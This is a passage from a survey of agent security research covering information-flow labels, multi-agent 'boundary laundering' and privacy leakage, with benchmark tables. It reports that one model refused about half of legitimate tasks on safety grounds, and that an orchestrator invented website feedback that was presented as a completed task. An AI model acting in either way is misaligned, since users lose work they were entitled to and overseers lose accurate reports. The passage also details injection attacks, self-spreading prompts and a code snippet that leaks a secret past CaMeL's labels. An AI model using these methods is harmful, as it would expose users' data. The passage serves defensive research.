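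Most of this lost utility comes from over-tainting, which means giving data a more restrictive label than its real origins justify. The rules are this cautious because nobody can yet reliably separate the influence of different sources inside a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this as an open research challenge.

An attacker can exploit this caution to block a legitimate message just by emailing the user. Suppose the controller treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues suggest. A colleague's report on Project X might have the user, the colleague and the manager as readers, while the attacker's email about the project has only the user and the attacker. The user is the only person permitted to read both, so the controller refuses to send a summary of them to the manager.

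One remedy is to propagate labels only from the messages that influenced the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others for doing this. It looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar response, then generates the response again from that set alone. If the attacker's email contributed nothing, the new response doesn't carry the email's label. The RTBAS system estimates influence from the model's attention (a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of its input) or by asking a language model to judge.

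An estimate of influence can be wrong, and an attacker has reason to cause errors by writing text that affects the output without seeming to. Regenerating the response from only the kept messages is safer, since text the model doesn't receive can't enter the new response. But the attacker's email may still influence which messages are kept. For example, it could cause the system to drop an honest warning about the project, and the summary's label wouldn't show that influence.

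The second remedy tracks the origin of each argument in a tool call separately, instead of treating the whole call as trusted or untrusted. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, credits a system called PACT with showing that this can recover utility. In Santos-Grueiro's own system, CXI, a log from an automated software test may supply the path of the file that failed, but it may not determine which tool is used, mark a change as approved or cause the agent to repeat an action. Permission to use the path in one field doesn't extend to others.

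CXI records everything that could have influenced each protected argument or the decision to make the call at all, and it rejects a call if this record is missing or unclear. Tracking only the source of an argument's text would miss attacks that influence which trusted value the model picks. For example, a tool's name can come from a trusted list even though an untrusted log led the model to pick it. In the Project X case, the addresses of the manager and the finance director might both come from the company directory, but an attacker's email could still lead the model to choose the director.

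Recording influence brings back the original difficulty, because untrusted text that a model has read may affect every argument. CXI avoids this only where trusted software can check a narrow value and release it for one use. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, no unauthorised action got through, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that authorised actions are correct, since an agent can have permission to change a file and still write a bad patch.

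The third remedy is to make deliberate exceptions. Endorsement raises the trust given to a piece of data, and declassification widens its permitted readers. The user could declassify the blocked Project X summary for the manager, but would need to read it first, because an injected instruction might have made the quarantined model include a private detail from another email.

Garby and colleagues tested endorsement in an agent called Randori. The agent first develops a program using simulated tools, where no attacker can reach it. Once the program works, the agent runs it on the real data. The program can contain endorsements, but the model has to write them before it reads any real data. For instance, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the program can endorse the file's payment details in advance.

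They ran the 16 tasks of AgentDojo's banking suite three times each:

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% |

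With so few tasks, each figure is uncertain by roughly 20 points or more, so the loss from removing endorsement might be due to chance. Some loss would still be expected, because three of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which the label rules forbid unless an exception is made.

Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against Randori with endorsement. In both, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent had endorsed the file, so the controller allowed the payment. Without endorsement, the controller would have blocked it, along with any legitimate payment described in a file.

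The labels also did less than the small number of successful attacks suggests, because only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack tested them. In the other 97, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain, so fixing the program in advance was enough to stop it.

The main objection to endorsement is that someone or something has to decide when to use it. In Randori a language model decides, and Garby and colleagues admit that nothing stops it from endorsing too freely. Costa and colleagues mention a system that might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The label would then be only as reliable as the classifier, the kind of defence labels were supposed to replace.

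### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies into something an outsider can see. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the stored data that differ only in secrets. An outsider can't tell them apart, which Costa and colleagues write as d₁ =ₗ d₂. Let g be the combined effect of one particular sequence of tool calls on the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every sequence it might carry out,

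d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

In other words, if the agent makes the same calls in both cases, the outsider sees the same results.

Explicit secrecy ignores what an outsider learns from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads the confidential Project X budget and adds "Review meeting on Friday" to a public calendar only if the project has overspent. The entry's wording doesn't depend on the budget, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who sees the entry and knows the rule learns that the project has overspent.

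Noninterference, which lets nothing an outsider sees depend on a secret, also rules out this leak. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid calling a tool that writes something public after one that may have read a secret. They note that web browsers and a well-known privacy monitor for smartphones accept explicit secrecy as a practical compromise.

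Garby and colleagues warn that an agent's choices can leak data efficiently. A single choice may reveal little, but an agent that makes many small decisions could reveal a whole document. They also dislike the exception for small values such as booleans, because someone reviewing a run can't tell whether an accepted value was a harmless answer or a leak.

Tracking choices is harder than it looks. CaMeL can label an action with the conditions that led to it, but Garby and colleagues found a way around this with a program that looks roughly like this:

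```
check = True
rich = True
if balance > limit:
    check = False
if check:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "The balance is high")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets `check` to false, and CaMeL labels that variable secret. The program then skips the line that would change `rich`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, so `rich` stays public and true, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, the program sets `rich` to false and sends nothing. The attacker learns whether the balance is high from a variable that CaMeL still labels public.

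A program can leak a secret by letting a secret condition decide whether something public changes. Researchers have known this since the 1970s, and the standard solution is to stop the program before it makes such a change. An observer may still notice that the program didn't finish, which reveals about one bit per run, and most systems allow this leak. But CaMeL retries failed programs using ordinary software outside its label checks. Garby and colleagues show that this could let an attacker repeat the leak and recover a whole secret one bit at a time. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make it count as trusted.

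### A guarantee for programs that call language models

To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and the conversation with the model is labeled with the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. The program can copy or clear a conversation or start a separate one, so a developer can implement the Dual LLM pattern without it being built into the system. If a secret condition would make the program add a message to a public conversation, the program stops. The label rules also apply to retries, because they happen inside the language.

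Ordinary noninterference has to change for language models because the same input can produce different outputs. The calculus compares probabilities instead. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result an observer could see, starting from two states that differ only in secrets. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The two are compatible if there is a third set of probabilities ω such that, for every result x,

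μ(x) ≤ ω(x), ν(x) ≤ ω(x), and Σₓ ω(x) ≤ 1.

Suppose the observer could see one of two emails. With one secret, each email appears half the time. With another, the first appears 40% of the time, the second appears 50% of the time, and the program stops without finishing in the remaining 10% of runs. These are compatible because ω can be 50% for each email, and the only difference is how often the program finishes. If the second secret gave 60% and 40% instead, ω would have to be at least 60% and 50%, which adds up to more than 100%. The guarantee rules this case out because the program would be leaking information through its choice of email.

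The definition also limits how different the observer's results can be:

½ Σₓ |μ(x) − ν(x)| ≤ (p + q) / 2,

where p and q are the probabilities that the program doesn't finish in each case. In the permitted example, both sides equal 5%. For programs that always finish, the right-hand side is zero, so the secret can't affect the probabilities at all.

Garby and colleagues proved that any program in the calculus that contains no endorsements has this property, even if a model writes the program while the agent is running. They checked the proof by computer, and it applies to the same software that calls the model. Endorsement weakens only the integrity part of the guarantee. An attacker may influence an endorsed value, but endorsing it can't turn a secret into public data.

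The proof assumes that the developer labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. It also treats all tools and data as part of the program, an acknowledged limitation because a real agent depends on outside services. More generally, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes labels and the software that propagates them among the components that must work correctly for the system to be secure.

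### Tracing influence after the agent has acted

Strict label rules don't need to recognise an attacker's text, because everything the model produces inherits the label whether or not the text changed. A system that tries to avoid over-tainting does need to work out what influenced what. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which does this from an agent's log after it has finished. It looks for three kinds of influence:

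- **Rewritten content.** A web page tells a research agent to put a confidential patient note in its report in new words. NeuroTaint compares meanings as well as exact text, so it can link the report to the page.
- **Choice of action.** A search result persuades an agent to send its findings to an outside server instead of running some code. NeuroTaint replaces the search result with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have contacted the server.
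- **Memory.** An agent saves a confidential forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint stores the label with the saved forecast and recovers it when the agent loads the forecast again.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found about 94% of all real flows. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a version of FIDES.

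Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find, which favours their system. The comparison may also underrate FIDES. They say FIDES misses the search result that changed the agent's action, because their version of it looks for known paths between tools. In Costa and colleagues' design, reading that result would make the whole context untrusted, and the policy would block the request to the outside server regardless of what caused it. Costa and colleagues' formal model also keeps labels on stored data, though a developer would have to save those labels between sessions.

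NeuroTaint examines the log after the email has gone out, so it can't prevent an attack. It also misses some flows that a strict label rule would catch if the labels were right. But an investigator can use it to find which email or web page probably caused a bad action, while a label on the whole context shows only that something in it was untrusted.

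## Does the protection survive when agents call other agents?

Fixed plans and labels protect a single agent. Many developers now split a task among several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and protecting each agent separately may not protect the group.

### When one agent is another agent's user

According to OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a developer can have one agent hand over to a specialist, or keep a main agent responsible for the final answer and let it call specialists as helpers. Strands Agents' *Agents as Tools* recommends the second arrangement, partly because each specialist can have instructions and tools suited to its task.

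In this arrangement, the main agent is the parent and the helper is its child. The parent calls the child like any other tool, sending a request in plain text and getting text back. The child treats the parent as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues study systems where these calls form a tree. Each agent except the top one has exactly one parent, and only the top agent deals with the human user.

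For Project X, the top agent might call a mail agent that can search the mailbox and a sending agent that can send messages. This separates privileges, since the mail agent reads the attacker's email but can't send anything. However, the sending agent has to get what to send from its parent's request, and it can't distinguish the user's words in that request from other text.

### How injections spread between agents

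Researchers did not yet have strong defences for single agents when they learned that injected instructions could spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, a demonstration that a prompt could spread like a computer worm by making AI applications pass on copies of it. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) applied the attack inside a single system, testing chains of agents in which the first read an email, PDF or web page and the others worked on its output. The attacker's text instructed each agent to drop its task, carry out a step of the attack and copy the text into its reply. To steal data, one infected agent added private records to the copied text and a later one wrote code to send them out.

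Lee and Tiwari also varied how much of the conversation each agent could see. Attack success was about 20% lower when agents saw only part of the earlier messages, because the text stopped spreading if a single agent failed to copy it. Labelling each reply as coming from an agent didn't stop the attack by itself, but it helped when combined with other defences. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their success rates are a poor guide to current models.

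An attack can also spread without copying itself. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) planted a false error message in a file, claiming that the file could be viewed only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reported this error to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work, and the orchestrator asked another agent to run the file. In tests on three open-source frameworks, a malicious web page got the system to run the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models. Triedman and colleagues compare this to laundering because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as an ordinary report from one of its own agents.

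### Three protected agents that fail together

CaMeL appears to prevent this. Its privileged model writes the whole program before the agent reads any untrusted data. A CaMeL orchestrator stores its helpers' reports in variables, so its privileged model never reads the false error message. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether running CaMeL in every agent is enough.

Their system has an orchestrator, a database agent that can run queries, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicant information to go to Julie on Slack. The attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's program is:

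```
raw_info = database_agent("Retrieve the job applicant information")
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise this", raw_info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The attack then works as follows:

1. The database agent runs its query and returns the records, including the attacker's instruction. Its privileged model never sees them.
2. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises the records, and the instruction survives in the summary. The orchestrator's privileged model doesn't see the summary either.
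3. The orchestrator's program joins the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and sends the result to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats the whole text as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the attacker's instruction. It writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

Every agent followed its own plan. The first two programs were the same with and without the attack, and the notification agent fixed its plan before it called any tool, as CaMeL requires. The failure happened because the notification agent's "user" was another program that had pasted a stranger's text into the request. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for cases like this, where untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction because one agent passes it to another as a request. The Project X system would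 fail in the same way if its top agent asked the sending agent to "send this summary to my manager" and pasted in the summary.

The agents in this test ran without security policies. A label-based policy probably wouldn't have helped the notification agent, because the summary arrived as part of its user's request, without the label that had marked it as untrusted.

Protecting agents individually stops some attacks on groups of agents. In *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker hides an instruction in a public table of staff departments. When someone with access to private records asks an ordinary question, the instruction makes the database agent fetch employees' social security numbers and get the orchestrator to have them emailed out. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated it with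 CaMeL in every agent, and it failed in all five trials. Five trials are very few, but there is good reason to expect this result. The attack needs a query that the user never asked for, and the database agent's privileged model can't add one in response to text it never reads.

### Why the guarantee doesn't compose

Control-flow integrity confines an agent to a plan fixed by trusted information. Peters-Gill and colleagues claim that a system can lack this property even if every agent in it has it. They claim that a tree of two or more agents lacks it whenever at least one tool returns untrusted data.

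The claim rests on what they call an expressivity assumption, which says that the agents can carry out certain simple requests. Counting child agents as tools, it has two parts:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result to its user.
- For any two tools an agent has, which may be the same tool, some request makes the agent call one and then call the other with arguments that depend on the first result.

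The proof starts with an agent A that has a tool returning untrusted data. Suppose A has a child, B. By the second part of the assumption, some request makes A call the tool and then send B an instruction that depends on the result. B treats this instruction as if it came from its user, so B's plan depends on untrusted data.

If A has no child, it must have a parent, P. By the first part of the assumption, some request makes A return its untrusted result to P. By the second part, some request makes P call A and then call A again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. A's plan for the second call then depends on untrusted data. So a system with only one helper can fail, even if that helper does all the reading and acting.

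The assumption is mild if the parent can write any request. Most useful delegation involves finding information and then asking for something to be done with it, as in the request to send Julie a summary. But the claim requires only one vulnerable request, so it doesn't show that most requests are vulnerable.

The proof also needs a stronger sense of "depend" than the wording suggests. It works if the second request can include text from the first result. Suppose a parent instead sends one of two fixed messages, depending on whether an email mentions a delay. Its request depends on untrusted data, but the user's instruction still determines what the child can do in either case. Peters-Gill and colleagues count this as branch steering, which control-flow integrity allows. The claim also wouldn't apply if agents could exchange only numbers or choices from a vetted list, like the typed reports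 described earlier. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by restricting what one agent may write to another, but this makes delegation much less flexible.

### How multi-CaMeL separates requests from data

Multi-CaMeL, the remedy that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, lets agents pass each other any text but keeps the text out of the request. Each call to a child has two arguments. The message is an instruction that the child's privileged model reads. The variables are opaque to that model, although its program can fetch them while running. For Project X, the top agent's program might look like this:

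```
emails = mail_agent(
    message="Return recent emails about Project X",
    variables={})
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise the progress", emails)
sending_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'body' to the user's manager",
    variables={"body": summary})
```

The sending agent's privileged model receives the message and the name `body`, but not the summary, so an instruction hidden in the summary can no longer add a second email to that model's plan.

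The parent's model might paste the summary into the message by mistake, even if it is told to use the two arguments correctly, so the interpreter that runs the program rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This applies even to trusted tools, so an address from the company directory must also be passed as a variable. The interpreter keeps each variable's labels when the variable passes to another agent, which lets a security policy check a value's origin even after it has passed through several agents.

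The user's request fixes the top agent's plan, which contains every message that agent could send. Each message fixes the plan of the child agent that receives it, and so on down the tree. Together these plans form one large plan that untrusted data can't extend, though it can still select among the branches.

This argument assumes that the interpreter always recognises when a message depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that Multi-CaMeL inherits CaMeL's interpreter, including the missed dependencies that Garby and colleagues found. But Multi-CaMeL doesn't automatically retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak through retries.

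### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the difference, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo. They divided the tools in each simulated workplace among two to four helper agents under an orchestrator. The workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. Dividing the tools changed undefended models' success rates by at most about 5 percentage points in either direction, so it didn't make the tasks much harder. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and protection, without security policies.

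| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent individually. Judging from the percentages, only about nine of 4,745 attacks got through that defence, and all of them used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all, but the benchmark alone is weak evidence for it. Better evidence comes from the guarantee and the job-applicant example, which shows that an ordinary request can trigger the failure.

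An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could probably succeed more often. A standard AgentDojo attack has to reach a helper agent with the right tool, but these attacks weren't written to target one. Agents running CaMeL also fail many legitimate tasks, and an agent that stops early can't pass on the attacker's text.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so for that model the benchmark can measure CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model tested.

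In one failure under individual protection, the user asked for Dora and Eve to be sent feedback on their websites. The sites contained an instruction to send Alice a malicious link. The orchestrator, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, pasted the text of Dora's site into its request to the Slack agent, which sent Alice the link.

In a published multi-CaMeL run of the same task with a different injection, the attack failed, but the run had two other problems. The orchestrator's privileged model wrote the feedback before any agent had visited the sites, praising Dora's "clean design and user-friendly interface". Peters-Gill and colleagues present this run as a completed task, although the feedback was invented. The program also took Dora's email address from her website and invited it to the company's Slack workspace. If an attacker had changed the address on the page, the agent would have invited the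 attacker. CaMeL's policies are designed to stop this data-flow attack, but the test had no policies.

### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers also used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four helpers answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. A language model judges the results against the expected answers. The researchers used 112 of the 141 tasks because the data needed for the other 29 didn't exist. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack.

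| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
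| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, models lost an average of 21.6 percentage points under individual CaMeL and another 3.2 under multi-CaMeL. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points under individual CaMeL and another 0.85 under multi-CaMeL. Losses varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16.1 points when it moved to multi-CaMeL, while two models did slightly better, probably by chance. Fable 5 lost 21.4 points under individual CaMeL, more than the older GPT-4.1, so the smaller average for the strongest models is largely due to GPT-5.5.

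The additional drop in task completion was larger on MultiAgentDojo, where multi-CaMeL's completion rate averaged about 9 percentage points below individual CaMeL's. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each completed over a third fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with individual CaMeL. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by 7.2 points and Fable 5's by only one.

The results for Fable 5 are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 legitimate tasks on safety grounds. That count presumably includes any task it refused under at least one type of protection, since it completed about 67 of the 97 without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that features of a well-known security benchmark made the model cautious. On the 45 tasks with no refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. The drop appears small, but the estimate is rough because there are so few tasks.

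Most failures under both versions of CaMeL came from the usual limit of fixed plans, which can't add a step when a tool's result calls for one. When the requested data was missing, helpers also sometimes returned data for a slightly different machine or period, and the parent's program used it without detecting the mismatch. An ordinary orchestrator could have read the answer and queried the helper again.

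A looser design may keep more of this flexibility. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lets agents communicate freely but attaches labels to the request and carries them along every message and delegated task. Before an irreversible action, such as sending data outside, software checks the labels along the whole path that led to it. On ASB, a prompt injection benchmark, attack success fell from 71.8% to 11.8%, while completed tasks fell only from 96.5% to 92.4%. The protection is weaker because language models assign some of the labels and reconstruct what happened at each step, so the software applies its rules exactly but to records that may be wrong.

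### Limiting what a child agent may do

Multi-CaMeL can enforce security policies across agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on such policies. In its system, the child agent can still see the attacker's text, but it receives only a limited grant of authority, and software outside the model checks each action against that grant.

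A grant names the agent that holds it, the purpose, the labels of the data the agent may handle, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations and how many further levels of delegation are allowed. An agent can pass on part of its authority but can't add to it. If L, O and S are the permitted labels, operations and destinations, and d is the remaining depth, then every delegation must satisfy

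L(child) ⊆ L(parent), O(child) ⊆ O(parent), S(child) ⊆ S(parent) and d(child) < d(parent).

Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant derived from it, so a helper that starts work after the user cancels the task can't use its old permission.

In the job applicant example, the notification agent could hold a grant to send the summary only to Julie on Slack. Its model would still read the attacker's instruction and might still propose the email, but the software would refuse to send it. In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, one open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 attacked cases and another did so in 44 of 45, and the software blocked every one of these actions.

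The protection was less complete in a separate study of 90 longer conversations, where leakage fell from 84.4% to 20%. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this method cannot prevent some leaks. If an agent may send data to a destination that an outsider can observe, no check that ignores the content and amount of the data can prevent a leak there. For example, an agent with permission to comment on a public code repository could reveal a secret vulnerability in its comment. The system also depends on the first grant being narrow enough. The prototype creates this grant from templates, and the software won't correct one that is too broad.

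If agents sign their messages instead, each one can verify who sent a request, but not whether the sender should be allowed to make it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested signing in a chain where one agent approves actions and another executes them. They replaced the approving agent with a program that forged approvals. When the attacker had the signing key, checking signatures stopped none of the unsafe actions. An independent list of permitted actions stopped all of them, even though the attacker still controlled the approving agent.

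Safin and colleagues wrote their list by hand, and it agreed with the correct answer on all 60 of their tasks. This perfect result gives little evidence of how hard it is to write such a list for real work. They also found that a false approval hidden in a document never caused an unsafe action, but it made the approving model so overcautious that it rejected about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding another model to remove such claims reduced the rejection rate to 7.4%.

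### Agents without a common parent

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where every request can be traced back to one user. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to an agent with several parents if each new parent started a fresh conversation. If the agent kept its history, text from one parent's untrusted data could influence its work for another. Agents that talk as equals, share a memory or pass messages in a loop are harder to protect, because there may be no single user whose instructions count as trusted and no clear point at which to separate requests from data.

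The protection is also harder to maintain when different organisations run the agents. Suppose a user's travel agent asks an airline's agent to change a booking. The travel agent can put the instruction in one field and the untrusted data in another, but it can't ensure that the airline's software keeps them apart. The airline receives the message from a stranger's agent, so even the instruction field may contain an attack. Each company therefore has to treat the other's messages as untrusted and decide for itself what they can cause its agents to do.

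Agents also have to preserve labels when they pass data to each other. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and concludes that a system can be unsafe even when every step is valid on its own. This happens when a summary or a delegated request loses information that a later check needs, such as where the data came from or what the user authorised. In open systems, which agents can join or leave, a design may be safe as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, but an attacker who can create agents can raise that share at will. Yang and colleagues therefore consider a safety claim based on such a threshold incomplete unless it specifies who may join and how the system verifies their identity.

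## Does showing each agent less keep private information from spreading?

Agents can spread private data during ordinary work, without any attacker. Suppose one of the Project X emails says a deadline slipped because the lead engineer is recovering from surgery. The manager needs to know about the delay. If the mail agent also reports the reason, the sending agent, the manager and the log all receive a medical fact the task didn't require.

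### Contextual integrity

Research on such leaks usually starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information. Whether it does depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the purpose of sharing it.

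The same fact can therefore be proper to share in one message but not in another. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which may properly go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. The engineer might tell the personnel department about the surgery, and that department's agent might tell a scheduling agent which days the engineer is away. It would be improper to also tell the scheduling agent the reason, even though both agents work for the same company.

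Choosing which messages each agent sees isn't precise enough for this, because the dates and the reason may be in the same message. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, apply the rule to single values instead. Their function

A(v, t, c, r, p)

returns "allow" or "sanitise" for a value v of type t, sent over channel c to recipient r. The last term, p, records whether the recipient was one of the original agents or joined when the system grew. Permission for one recipient doesn't extend to any other.

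*MuPPET* (2026) points out that a group with N recipients and K private facts has N × K pairings of recipient and fact, each of which has to be appropriate. Five agents and 20 facts give 100 pairings. In the paper's experiments, assistants leaked substantially more in group conversations than in one-to-one conversations.

### Removing data before the conversation starts

Data minimisation means giving an agent only the data its task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent, which needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

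Bagdasarian and colleagues applied this idea to language model assistants in 2024. Their system, AirGapAgent, redacts personal data that a task doesn't need, which reduces what outside services can learn. Deciding in advance what the task needs is difficult, and another language model usually makes that decision.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measured how well current models make such decisions, using 265 scenarios in which several colleagues share one system of agents. Each fact is labeled with whether the task needs it and which users may know it. Every task can be solved without revealing anything improperly.

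A single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol gathered 97.0% of the facts its tasks needed, but it also included 24.8% of the facts it should have left out. Gupta and colleagues added two filters in the style of AirGapAgent. The better one, PrivacyChecker, cut the share of facts wrongly included to about 6%, but it also reduced the share of needed facts to 77.9%. Both filters worked on the model's output, so this is an indirect test of removing data before the model sees it.

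The errors were concentrated where private information looked useful. GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason for someone's absence from a meeting, and 42.9% of the facts that seemed to bear on the decision but didn't. Removing whole records therefore isn't enough, and someone has to rewrite "away for surgery" as "away". Supplying such rewritten facts with a note about what was private reduced violations substantially, but this required knowing the right answer in advance.

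### Dividing the data among agents

Gupta and colleagues also tested giving each user a separate agent that sees only that user's data. The agents communicate through a coordinator in one layout and directly with each other in another. The table averages results for eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, all with strong instructions to protect privacy.

| Layout | Improper facts included | Facts exposed to the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Tasks completed correctly |
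|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 36.8% | 100% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

The 100% is true by definition, because all the users share one agent. Showing each agent less did reduce the spread of private facts, largely because the agents shared less information of every kind. With direct contact, Claude Fable 5.1's share of improper facts fell from 40.3% to 11.4%, while its task completion fell relatively little, from 83.3% to 71.1%.

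Even so, 80% to 100% of the runs in the divided systems either leaked something or missed a needed fact. The percentages of leaked facts are somewhat high by design, because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run.

Shared memory undid much of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol agents that communicated directly both private memories and a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, and their messages contained fewer facts they shouldn't have shared. But exposure to the wrong users rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 35.6–50.0%. The agents sent fewer messages because they read from the shared memory instead, so some of the leaks moved from messages to memory.

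### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured leaks inside the system as well as in its answers. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task needs three of them. The researchers ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, using five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a leak whenever a field the task didn't need appeared in the text they checked.

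| Where the leak appeared | Share of 4,979 runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Anywhere in the two-agent system | 68.9% |

Using two agents reduced leaks in the final answer but increased them overall. In 41.7% of runs, private information leaked into a message or the memory but not into the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Among runs that leaked anywhere, about 60% had a clean final answer, so the 41.7% figure understates the problem.

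A smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model covered logs and tool calls. Depending on the model, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of these scenarios. Logs leaked more often than tool calls because they included the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, leaked in 74% of its tool calls and 85% of its logs.

Half of the scenarios contained an attack, but attacks seem to have made little difference to how often messages leaked. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. A separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found message leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to attacks, but their own breakdown doesn't support this, so the exact leak rate is uncertain.

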